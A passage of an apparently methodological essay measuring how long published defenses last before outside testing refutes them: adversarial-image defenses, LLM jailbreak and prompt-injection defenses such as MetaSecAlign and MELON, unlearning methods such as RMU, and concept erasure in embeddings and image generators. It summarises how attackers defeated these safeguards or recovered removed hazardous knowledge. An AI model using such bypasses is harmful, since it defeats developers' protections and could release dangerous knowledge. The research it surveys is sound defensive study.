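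Carlini complains in the blog post that these defenses failed in much the same way as the 2018 ones. Several papers argued at length that useless gradients did not explain their results, but he says that useless gradients were the explanation in every such case. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defense. More testing by designers therefore did not mean that their claims were more likely to survive, at least in this batch.

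The testers took some precautions against their own mistakes. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the designers' results with the original, weaker attacks, so they probably did not test a faulty copy. They also showed the designers their findings. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defenses and offered to share code or altered images. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply to the first message. These refutations are unusually clear-cut compared with the Sabre dispute.

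The 2025 batch moved from images to text. Some of its 12 defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce harmful material against its developer's wishes. Others target prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that a model working for another person will follow them. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defenses with a mix of automated and human attacks. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

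Nasr and colleagues think testing practice had gotten worse. Many designers of language model defenses had tried only fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attacks that they had not adapted to the defense. The clearest case is MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as email. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting. Even if every attack works on an unprotected model, the defense's reduction in attack success fell from 98 percentage points to 4, a loss of about 96%.

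Nasr and colleagues built their own versions of two other defenses in the batch and tested them on AgentDojo: Spotlighting, which marks the text a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The low starting attack success rate for both, about 1%, comes from the testers' own run with the old attacks. A coder should look up what the designers claimed, and on which tasks, before calling the result a refutation.

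MELON runs a model twice and compares the actions it takes, so its protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing the text used in the second run. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Assuming that the claimed attack success rate was near zero and that every attack works on an unprotected model, the refutation is full if the claim's threat model includes an attacker who has read the paper and the code, and partial if it treats the text as a secret key. On the same assumptions, the refutation of PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, is partial, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

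Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because the defenses faced different tasks and attacks. The 71% for PIGuard and the 96% for MetaSecAlign come from the same set of tasks, but the 100% that the team reached against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, comes from a different one, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the 12 defenses.

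### The lags

For the ICLR 2018 batch, the measured lag depends heavily on the start date, even though the end date is certain. Athalye and colleagues posted their results on 1 February 2018, and the ICLR schedule gives exact dates for each earlier stage.

| Start date | Day | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 27 October 2017 | 97 |
| Deadline for reviews | 27 November 2017 | 66 |
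| End of discussion with reviewers | 5 January 2018 | 27 |
| Acceptance | 29 January 2018 | 3 |
| Conference opens | 30 April 2018 | −88 |

Submission is the best of these starting points because ICLR reviewed papers openly, so outsiders could read most claims months before the conference accepted them. According to the ICLR reviewing rules, anyone could read the reviews online, and authors could join the discussion of any submitted paper at any time. If a defense had already appeared as a preprint, its lag is longer than 97 days.

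The lag could also be shorter for some claims, because authors could revise their papers as often as they liked once the reviews were up, and a claimed accuracy might first have appeared in a revision. A number added on 5 January, the last day of discussion, would have a lag of 27 days.

The lag from acceptance is 3 days for every defense in the batch. This figure reflects when the testers chose to post their results and is almost no guide to how hard the defenses were to break. The team must have started before the decisions came out, since nobody designs, runs and writes up attacks on nine defenses in three days. It would therefore be true but misleading to say that most of these defenses were broken within three days of acceptance.

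The preprint index numbers give the month of publication for six of the seven papers in the 2017 batch. One appeared in December 2016, two in February 2017, one in March and two in April. Carlini and Wagner's re-evaluation followed in May. The lag was therefore between 121 and 181 days for the December paper and between 1 and 60 days for the April papers. The median lag for all seven is between 31 and 119 days, whenever the seventh paper appeared.

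The dates for the 2020 batch are less precise. Carlini announced the results on 20 February 2020 and wrote that the team had spent the previous two months breaking the defenses. If they had picked all 13 by the start of that work, even the newest claim stood for about 60 days. The earliest-dated paper in their list, from 2018, describes a defense called the robust sparse Fourier transform, which must have stood for at least 416 days. ME-Net, whose preprint dates from May 2019, stood for between 265 and 295 days.

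For the 2025 batch, the testers' references usually give a month or year for the version they cite. That version may be a revision, so most of these dates are the latest on which a defense could have become public. The lags are therefore minimums, counted from the last day of the cited month or year to 1 October 2025, the first day of the month in which Nasr and colleagues published.

| Defense | Attack success in the re-test | Cited version | Lag in days |
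|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Every case tested | February 2024 | 580 to 638 |
| Spotlighting | Above 95% | March 2024 | At least 549 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% | October 2024 | At least 335 |
| RPO | 98% | November 2024 | At least 305 |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 2024 | At least 274 |
| Protect AI detector | Above 90% | 2024 | At least 274 |
| PromptGuard | Above 90% | May 2025 | At least 123 |
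| Data Sentinel | Every case tested | May 2025 | At least 123 |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | July 2025 | At least 62 |
| PIGuard | 71% | July 2025 | At least 62 |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge | 2025 | No useful minimum |
| Model Armor | Above 90% | 2025 | No useful minimum |

StruQ's lag also has an upper limit, because the preprint's index number gives the month of its first version. The median lag is at least 198 days, even if we count the lag as zero for the two defenses dated only to 2025.

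Put together, the four batches look like this:

| Batch | Results public | Shortest lag | Median lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection methods, by paper | May 2017 | At most 60 | 31 to 119 | At least 121 |
| ICLR 2018, from submission | 1 February 2018 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| ICLR 2018, from acceptance | 1 February 2018 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three conferences | 20 February 2020 | About 60 or more | About 60 or more | At least 416 |
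| Language models | October 2025 | No useful minimum | At least 198 | At least 580 |

The ICLR rows cover the seven broken defenses and exclude earlier preprints and later revisions. The two defenses that held have no lag to measure, so they enter the dataset as censored claims that had survived a serious test by 1 February 2018.

### What a shared end date does to the lag

It would be easy to read the last table as a trend. The median was at most about four months in 2017 and at least six and a half months in 2025, so perhaps defenses had become harder to break. The data cannot support that conclusion. If a team publishes a batch on date $B$, and defense $i$ became public on date $t_i$, then its lag is

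$$L_i = B - t_i$$

and the difference between the lags of any two defenses in the batch is

$$L_i - L_j = t_j - t_i$$

When a batch re-evaluation refutes two defenses, both lags end on the same date, so the difference between them depends only on when the two papers appeared. StruQ has a longer lag than MetaSecAlign because it appeared more than a year earlier, regardless of which was harder to break. In the ICLR batch, every paper had the same submission deadline, so the shortest, median and longest lags are identical.

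The typical lag in a batch depends mostly on how old the selected defenses are. Suppose a team spends 60 days attacking a set of defenses and then publishes its results. If the lags are spread evenly from 60 days to two years, the median is about 395 days. If the team publishes six months later, the median rises to about 578 days, even though the defenses are the same. A team that selects only defenses from the latest conference will get a much shorter median, even if those defenses are just as weak.

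The attacks took little time by comparison. Tramèr's team of four worked through 13 defenses in two months, about one every five days. They report that they needed no new techniques, because the tools for a proper test were already well known. For most of ME-Net's lag of around nine months, therefore, nobody had published a proper test of it. The same was probably true of most of the other defenses.

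Code for the defenses became easier to get between the batches. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the designers did not release the code, even when asked. By the 2018 batch, the designers of four of the nine defenses had released complete code. In 2020, the testers could get the code for all 13, publicly or on request. This should have made attacks easier to carry out, but we can't tell from these batches' lags whether refutations came sooner.

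The batches measure whether a defense was breakable at the age when somebody tested it. Statisticians call this current status data, meaning that an inspector checks each item once and records whether it has failed by then, but not when it failed. About 97 days after submission, skilled attackers could break seven of the nine ICLR defenses at least in part, but they might have been able to do so on the first day. The ages would help show how long it takes to find a flaw if young defenses usually held and old ones usually failed. Nearly all the defenses in these four batches failed, whatever their age, so the ages provide very little information about that time.

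The lag to a batch re-evaluation is also only an upper limit on the lag to the first refutation. Somebody else may have broken one of the 44 defenses earlier, in a blog post or a less famous paper, and the batch would still list it as broken. Coders should search for earlier refutations of every defense in a batch, as they would for any other claim, and record which batch each row came from. Otherwise an analyst could mistake the 12 language model results for 12 separate events, when a delay in one team's work would have changed all 12 lags.

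Separate refutations give more accurate end dates than batches do, but failed attacks may go unpublished. When Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation after 243 days, they could publish as soon as they had finished with that one defense, without waiting for a dozen others. But they were not testing a fixed list of defenses, and if the attack had failed, there might have been no paper. Batches therefore give better counts of how many claims are refuted and are more likely to include a claim that held up.

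## Claims and refutations in machine unlearning

Unlearning claims are harder than robustness claims to match with their refutations, because designers of unlearning methods measure what a model outputs but often draw conclusions about what knowledge it contains. A model that fails questions on a topic may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions don't elicit. A paper's claim about removal can therefore be refuted within months even if its claim about outputs stands for years.

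The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so most designers can only compare their unlearned models with the original model and with random guessing.

### The Harry Potter model

In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich described in *Who's Harry Potter?* how they had tried to make Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with the over 184,000 GPU-hours Meta had used to train the model.

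Their method teaches the model to continue the books as if it had never read them, which requires a plausible substitute for each next word. Eldan and Russinovich first trained a copy of the model further on the books. Words that the copy scores higher than the original does are probably specific to the books, so they lowered the scores of those words:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

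Here each $v$ is a list of scores for possible next words, and $\alpha$ was 5. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases from the books and give neutral replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", then recorded the original model's predictions on the text with these replacements. They combined the two sets of predictions and trained the model to produce the combined predictions when it read the real text. Afterwards, the trained model named Harry's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon".

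To measure success, they gave the model 300 prompts and scored how much its completions drew on the books. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests barely moved. They wrote that they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall" Harry Potter content. They listed a few leaks, warned that their prompts might miss what a determined attacker could find, and released the model so that others could test it.

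Lynch, Guo and colleagues, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, took up the invitation in February 2024. They found that the unlearned model's familiarity stayed below the original model's in every test, including those with Spanish and Russian prompts. But they measured a drop of 77%, about 21% smaller than the claimed 98%. That is just over the 20% threshold for a partial refutation, and a difference in prompts or grading could explain the gap.

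Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked, because a high score requires words specific to the books, and the training teaches the model to avoid those words. They therefore tested the model on trivia questions. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse on questions with two options. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. For easy questions, the probes recovered the right answer as accurately from the unlearned model as from the original.

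Eldan and Russinovich gave no figure for trivia, so the claimed value $c$ in the formula for the share lost is unknown, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. Any real loss of recall would put $c$ below the original model's score $b$, and the re-test result $r$ was at least $b$. The share lost is then at least 1, so the claim about recall is fully refuted.

Another of the eight tests is weaker evidence. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, brought familiarity close to the original level. But the 8,000 sentences Lynch and colleagues used, about a tenth of the books, could have taught the model the material again.

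The claim appeared in October and the re-test the following February, so the lag was between 93 and 151 days. It was probably near the top of that range, because the preprint index numbers each month's papers in order, and the claim has an early number for October and the re-test a late one for February.

Lynch and colleagues were probably not the first. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), which has a lower arXiv number for February, reports recovering Harry Potter answers by changing the numbers that the model converts its input into. This requires a copy of the model, which Eldan and Russinovich had released. Lynch and colleagues also credit a similar trivia experiment to Shi and colleagues in 2023. If that experiment refuted the claim about recall, the lag is at most 91 days, so a coder needs to check it before recording a lag.

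More challenges followed. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) appeared in March but cites web pages accessed on 17 and 18 February. In April, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that questions in Russian easily drew out facts about the books. All these tests were easy to run because the model had been released, and a method without a public model might have gone untested for longer.

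### RMU and hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost over $200,000 to write, serve as a stand-in for such knowledge. The paper also proposed a method for removing the knowledge.

The method changes the activations, which are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. During training it minimizes the average of

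$$\big\|M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + k\,h)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

where $M_0$ gives the original model's activations at one layer, $M$ gives those of the model in training, $x_f$ is hazardous text and $x_r$ is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text a distance set by $k$ in some direction $h$. The second holds everything else in place, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

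On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues measured this for an attacker with API access, who sends prompts over the internet and sees only the model's output and the scores behind it.

Li and colleagues also concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", after linear probes did little better than chance on the unlearned models. In an experiment with just two questions, an automated search for prompts broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that the method "removes hazardous knowledge".

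In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested the public Zephyr model with a range of methods. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

| Test | Accuracy | Share of the unlearning lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 6% |
| Adding optimized text to the prompt | 53.9% | 70% |
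| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the removed material | 62.4% | 94% |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 101% |

Ten examples of unrelated text can't teach a model hazardous biology, and removing directions from the activations doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This fully refutes the claim that the knowledge was removed, with a lag of 154 to 213 days.

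The next month, Deeb and Roger (2024) reached a similar result in a different way in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* According to Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the removed material and recovered other facts not directly related to it. This worked on RMU and two other unlearning methods. Their result confirms the refutation but doesn't change the lag.

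Two details could shorten the lag. First, in the version described above, the method is called CUT, and $h$ comes from comparing the model's activations when it is told it is a novice and when it is told it is an expert. The version published at ICML in 2024 uses the name Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Łucki and colleagues remark that RMU adds persistent noise, which may mean that the designers also changed how they choose $h$. If so, Łucki's group tested a revision that became public after March. Second, one copy of the paper that still uses the name CUT cites White House documents from 2025, so somebody must have edited it later. A coder should check its figures against the first version.

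### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU's designers assumed an attacker without access to the weights and had already reported that fine-tuning on the removed material undoes the method. Most of the tests in the table therefore fall outside the narrower claim about API access. The optimized text is harder to classify because anyone could send it through an API, but finding it required access to the model's internals. RMU's designers had used the same kind of search in their own robustness test, which is a reason to count the result as a partial refutation of that test, although they ran theirs on a different model.

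Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to close this loophole. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced one such method, TAR, in August 2024 to protect models with publicly downloadable weights from attackers who fine-tune them. The candidate refutation is a re-test by Qi and colleagues from December 2024. Those months give a lag of 92 to 152 days, but the row should stay provisional until a coder has confirmed both dates and recorded how much fine-tuning the designers said TAR would withstand. A re-test that used more fine-tuning than that would be out of scope.

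In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024), Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and another method with prompt attacks that did not use the weights, and recovered what Łucki and colleagues call moderate amounts of knowledge. Such attacks are the right kind of test for RMU's claim about API access.

In June 2025, however, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, reached a different verdict on RMU. They tried reworded, translated and padded questions on eight methods, and RMU's accuracy hardly changed. They argue that faulty answer formats explain many of the earlier successes better than surviving knowledge does. Only 40% of RMU's answers consisted of a single letter, as the test requires, and about 40% of those were right. The study scores all other answers as guesses:

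$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%$$

A tester who got the model to answer in the right format could raise that score without recovering any unlearned knowledge. Jang, Hossain and colleagues also measured accuracy from the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters and got much the same result, so bad formatting was probably not hiding many correct answers.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues posted in October 2024, was the clear failure among the eight. Adding irrelevant text before the question raised its accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Prompting alone therefore reversed about 75% of ELM's reduction in accuracy, which is a partial refutation. TAR held up, but its general knowledge score had also dropped, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the model being worse overall.

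How robust a method looks depends heavily on the type of test. RMU was among the hardest of the eight methods to break with prompts, but Łucki and colleagues found it the easiest to reverse by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on five examples of the removed material raised its score to 62.4%. The same fine-tuning raised the score to 47.4% for NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and to 57.3% for ordinary refusal training.

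A fourth kind of test reduces the numerical precision of a model's weights. Developers often round weights to save memory, and if unlearning has moved them only slightly, rounding can move some of them back. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) lists rounding among the ways researchers have recovered forgotten information. This is awkward for threat models because a developer could do it without an attacker.

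The main pairs are below. The lags are ranges because only the months are certain.

| Claim | First public | Evidence against it | Kind of test | Result | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model: recall erased | October 2023 | Lynch and colleagues, February 2024 | Changed questions, probes | Short answers slightly better than the original's | 93 to 151, or less if an earlier test counts |
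| Harry Potter model: familiarity down 98% | October 2023 | Lynch and colleagues, February 2024 | Same measure, run again | Down 77% | Borderline |
| RMU: knowledge removed | March 2024 | Łucki and colleagues, September 2024 | Relearning, changed activations | 29.9% to as much as 64.7% | 154 to 213 |
| RMU: safe behind an API | March 2024 | Doshi and Stickland, November 2024 | Changed prompts | Moderate recovery, disputed | 215 to 274 if upheld |
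| ELM: knowledge erased | October 2024 | Jang, Hossain and colleagues, June 2025 | Changed prompts | About 30% to 57.3% | 213 to 272 |
| TAR: resists fine-tuning | August 2024 | Qi and colleagues, December 2024 | Relearning | Provisional | 92 to 152 |

The starting figures for RMU and ELM come from the refuters' own runs. This makes little difference for RMU, because its designers reported a similar figure, 29.3%. A coder still needs the figure that ELM's designers reported.

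### Two claims with different lags

Whenever somebody gets an unlearned model to output the forgotten material, they also show that nobody had removed it. The reverse doesn't hold, because knowledge can remain in the weights without any known prompt bringing it out. If a paper makes both claims on the same day, then

$$L_{\text{removal}} \le L_{\text{output}}$$

The claim of removal can never outlast the claim about outputs, unless a faulty test has itself supplied the knowledge.

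The difference is large for RMU. Its claim of removal was refuted within 213 days. If coders reject the disputed result from November 2024, its claim about API access was still unrefuted in June 2025, at least 427 days after publication. A dataset with one row for RMU would show either a quick refutation or a long survival, depending on which sentence the coder had copied. Each claim in the paper needs its own row, and analysts should report the two kinds of claim separately. Otherwise the typical lag could change because designers had started to word their claims more carefully.

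"Unlearned" and "forgotten" can each mean that knowledge was removed from the model or only that the model's outputs changed. When a paper uses words like "erase" or "remove" but reports only test scores, a coder should enter both claims and quote the sentence behind each. A paper that explicitly claims only a change in outputs should get only the output row, even if later readers assumed more.

### Suppression and deletion

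*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) measured this distinction for twelve methods on an image classifier that was supposed to forget one class, such as birds. In the paper, deletion means that the model's layers no longer represent the forgotten class at all, while suppression means that the intermediate layers still represent it but the output doesn't show it.

They first found internal features that respond mainly to the forgotten class. They then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, and beyond:

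$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

Jang, Lee and colleagues count the forgetting as suppression if the classifier recognizes birds again. For eight of the twelve methods, accuracy rose back above 80% on both image collections in at least one layer. It stayed at 0% throughout for one method, EU-K, which resets whole layers.

Entering eight refutations would be a mistake, because one of the eight is the usual gold standard, a model retrained without the forgotten class. Jang, Lee and colleagues started the retraining from a model already trained on a huge general image collection. In their test, the retrained model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%. They conclude that the earlier training had left bird features behind. But the test also copies values from a model that recognizes birds and amplifies them tenfold, so some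 of that accuracy may come from the test itself. Either way, the result does not refute methods whose designers claimed only to match such a retrained model. One of these methods, SalUn, reached 96.3% on the same images, slightly less than the retrained model.

According to Khan and colleagues' summary, Feng and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluations of unlearning in language models can be inconclusive, because the test itself may inject information and because the result depends on the task. The fine-tuning test on a tenth of the Harry Potter books is open to the first objection. That objection largely doesn't apply to the ten unrelated examples used against RMU, or to a changed prompt that contains no facts about the topic. Coders should record what information each test gave the model, and treat a relearning result as disputed if the training data could have contained the answers.

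A better safeguard is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge. Khan and colleagues did this with models that answer questions about images. After they reordered the answer options, unlearned models still answered 25% of the questions they were meant to forget, while a model trained without those questions answered 6%. The 19-point gap is hard to explain by general ability.

They also found a flaw in test data that can undermine an unlearning claim before anyone attacks it. MMBench, a common benchmark, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. If a designer splits the rows at random, about half of the questions to be forgotten also appear in the set to be kept.

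*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared the internal states of image classifiers with those of ten retrained models, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. On images of the forgotten class, a further retrained model scored 0.800. SCRUB, a well-known unlearning method, scored only 0.517, even though its accuracy on that class was 0%. The original model, before any unlearning, was closer to the retrained models, at 0.580. This refutes any claim that SCRUB reproduces retraining internally, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there. A low score can also come from damage, as with UNSIR, another unlearning method, which wrecked the model and scored 0.017.

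Showing that a model retains information it was meant to forget requires recovering that information. In September 2026, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri tried this on image classifiers without any real images (*Source-Free Class Relearning*). They generated artificial internal states and retrained only the final layer. Forgotten classes could be recovered after several unlearning methods, and for a few of those methods, recovery worked better than it did on a model retrained without those classes. General features learned from other classes can't easily explain the result for those few. Other methods resisted recovery.

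### Methods from 2026

It is hard to find a 2026 method that has already withstood an outside test designed against it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that scores lower than RMU on the weapons questions in two larger models, with slightly better general knowledge. But RMU's score is already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a slightly lower score is very little evidence of deeper removal. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) also measures forgetting by accuracy on those questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes a fix for knowledge that leaks from a model's internal states, a more ambitious claim that can fairly be tested with probes.

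Some newer tests target older methods. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests RMU and two other methods in longer conversations. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests five methods, including RMU and ELM, and reports the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks achieves. This worst-case score suits a claim that no prompt will work, but the highest of several scores is partly due to chance. On the 1,273 biology questions, chance alone moves a score near 25% by about 1.2 points, so the best of ten useless attacks could score a couple of points above guessing.

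The new methods should therefore enter the dataset as censored claims, because outsiders have not yet tested them. RMU's record against prompts and EU-K's 0% result are better evidence, but each covers only one type of attack. RMU had also passed its designers' tests with probes before fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples undid its unlearning.

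## Claims and refutations in concept erasure

Two lines of work in concept erasure have very different lags. A 2016 method for removing gender bias from word representations was refuted after more than two and a half years. A 2023 method for removing objects, artistic styles and explicit content from an image generator was refuted after about five months. In both cases, as with unlearning, the question is whether the method had removed its target or only changed the result of one measurement.

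### Gender in word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Simple arithmetic on its vectors gives "man is to king as woman is to queen", but also the analogy in the paper's title. The researchers proposed a way to remove such stereotypes and concluded that applications could use the new embedding "without amplifying gender bias".

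Their measure of bias starts from ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he". They subtracted one vector in each pair from the other and found the single direction $g$ that best accounts for the ten differences. The bias of an embedding is the average overlap between $g$ and the words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|^c$$

Here $N$ is the set of neutral words and $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c = 1$, a list of 327 occupations scored 0.08. To remove the bias, they subtracted each neutral word's component along $g$ and scaled the vector back to length one:

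$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Every cosine in the first formula is now zero, so the measured bias is zero. They also proved that a further adjustment to the gendered pairs makes every neutral word equally far from both words in each pair. Nobody can refute these results because they follow from the subtraction itself, but they are not evidence about gender information elsewhere in the vectors.

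Bolukbasi and colleagues saw part of this problem. They noticed that "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words is gendered by definition, and called this indirect bias. They measured it as the share of the similarity between two neutral words that disappears when $g$ is removed, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". But their formula also gives zero for any two words with no component along $g$, so debiasing sets both measures to zero, whatever else the vectors contain.

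In *Lipstick on a Pig* (March 2019), Gonen and Goldberg tested the released embedding without relying on either measure. They chose equal numbers of words that had leaned strongly male and strongly female before debiasing. They first used a standard clustering program to divide 1,000 of these words into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. A third test showed that a word's nearest neighbors still reflected its original leaning.

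If the claim is that the gender information is gone, both scores should have fallen to 50%, which is chance. The share of the claimed protection lost is then

$$\frac{50 - 92.5}{50 - 99.9} \approx 85\%$$

for clustering and about 81% for the classifier, so both count as full refutations. The 50% is a coder's reading, however, because Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no figure for such tests and sometimes wrote only that they "reduce" bias.

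Some of the 88.88% may also come from ordinary differences in topic rather than bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. This objection matters less for the claim about applications, since a program that sorts job applicants could pick up the same patterns, whatever their source, and treat men and women differently.

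Only the publication months are certain, so the lag is between 943 and 1,003 days. The same researchers had posted an earlier paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, in June 2016. If that paper already made the claim, the lag is between 974 and 1,033 days.

Gonen and Goldberg refuted a second method, GN-GloVe, at the same time. Other researchers had published it in 2018, so the lag is between 60 and 454 days. Gonen and Goldberg mentioned a third method, adversarial debiasing, but did not test it. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021) examined that method more than two years later.

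### Erasure in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, changed the generator's weights so that a concept's name steers it away from the concept. If $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$ is the noise that the original model predicts in image $x_t$ at step $t$ for the name $c$, and $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ is its prediction without a prompt, they trained the new model to predict

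$$\epsilon(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\big]$$

The bracket is what the name adds to the prediction, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the new model moves in the opposite direction.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" first appeared on 13 March 2023. According to the abstract of the 16 March revision, the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This wording is unusually helpful to a coder because it includes an attacker with full access in the threat model.

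In August 2023, Pham, Marshall and Hegde argued in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* that concept erasure methods work like a filter on the prompt, so the model doesn't draw the concept when given its usual name but still can when something else refers to it. They tested this by keeping the model's weights fixed and searching for an artificial word that would bring the concept back.

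For ten kinds of object, a separate classifier recognized the object in 77.9% of the original generator's images on average. That share fell to 0.3% after erasure and rose to 59.7% with the artificial words. Recovery varied widely by object: parachutes returned almost completely, from 0% to 94.2%, while golf balls reached only 28.6%, compared with 96.2% for the original generator.

On average, erasure therefore lost about 77% of its effect. Pham and colleagues call the method completely circumvented, but this is a partial refutation by the 80% convention. The 77% figure is probably too high, because the unprotected value used to calculate it (77.9%) is the original generator's score with ordinary prompts, and it should come from running the same search on that generator. For churches, the search scored higher on the erased model (87.4%) than ordinary prompts did on the original (79.6%), so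 ordinary prompts do not set an upper limit. Even so, a 59.7% recovery rate is enough to refute a claim that nobody can circumvent the method.

The first version of the study covered five methods. A version dated 8 October 2023 added two more, Ablating Concepts and Unified Concept Editing (UCE). The table gives its results for images of two film stars. A celebrity detector recognized the stars in 90.9% of the original generator's images.

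| Method | First public | Recognized after erasure | Recognized after the search | Share lost | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion, by Gandikota's group | 13 March 2023 | 0.4% | 60.7% | 67% | 141 to 171 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 23 to 31 March 2023 | 0.3% | 47.0% | 52% | 123 to 161 |
| Selective Amnesia | January to June 2023 | 4.8% | 67.1% | 72% | 32 to 242 |
| Ablating Concepts | 23 March 2023 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 84% | 199 |
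| UCE | August 2023 | 0.0% | 62.3% | 69% | 38 to 68 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | By June 2023 | 5.0% | 72.3% | 78% | At least 32 |
| Negative Prompt | No formal claim | 44.7% | 73.2% | 62% | None |

The lags end on 8 October for two methods, UCE and Ablating Concepts, the second of which Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. For the other five methods, the lags end in August, when the first version of the refutation appeared. That version could not have covered UCE, which did not exist yet, so applying the August date to all seven methods would make UCE's lag close to zero or negative.

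The table has a further trap. The code that the designers of Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia released covers the erasure of people, but Pham and colleagues had to adapt the code for UCE and Ablating Concepts to do so. For those two, the results on people are an extension of the claim, and a coder should use the results for objects or styles instead. (Pham and colleagues also report an average recovery of 67.13% for people in their text, but the seven figures in their own table average 65.6%.)

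Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt steer image generation without changing the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without either method. The results for these two methods are out of scope unless their designers claimed protection against someone who has the weights.

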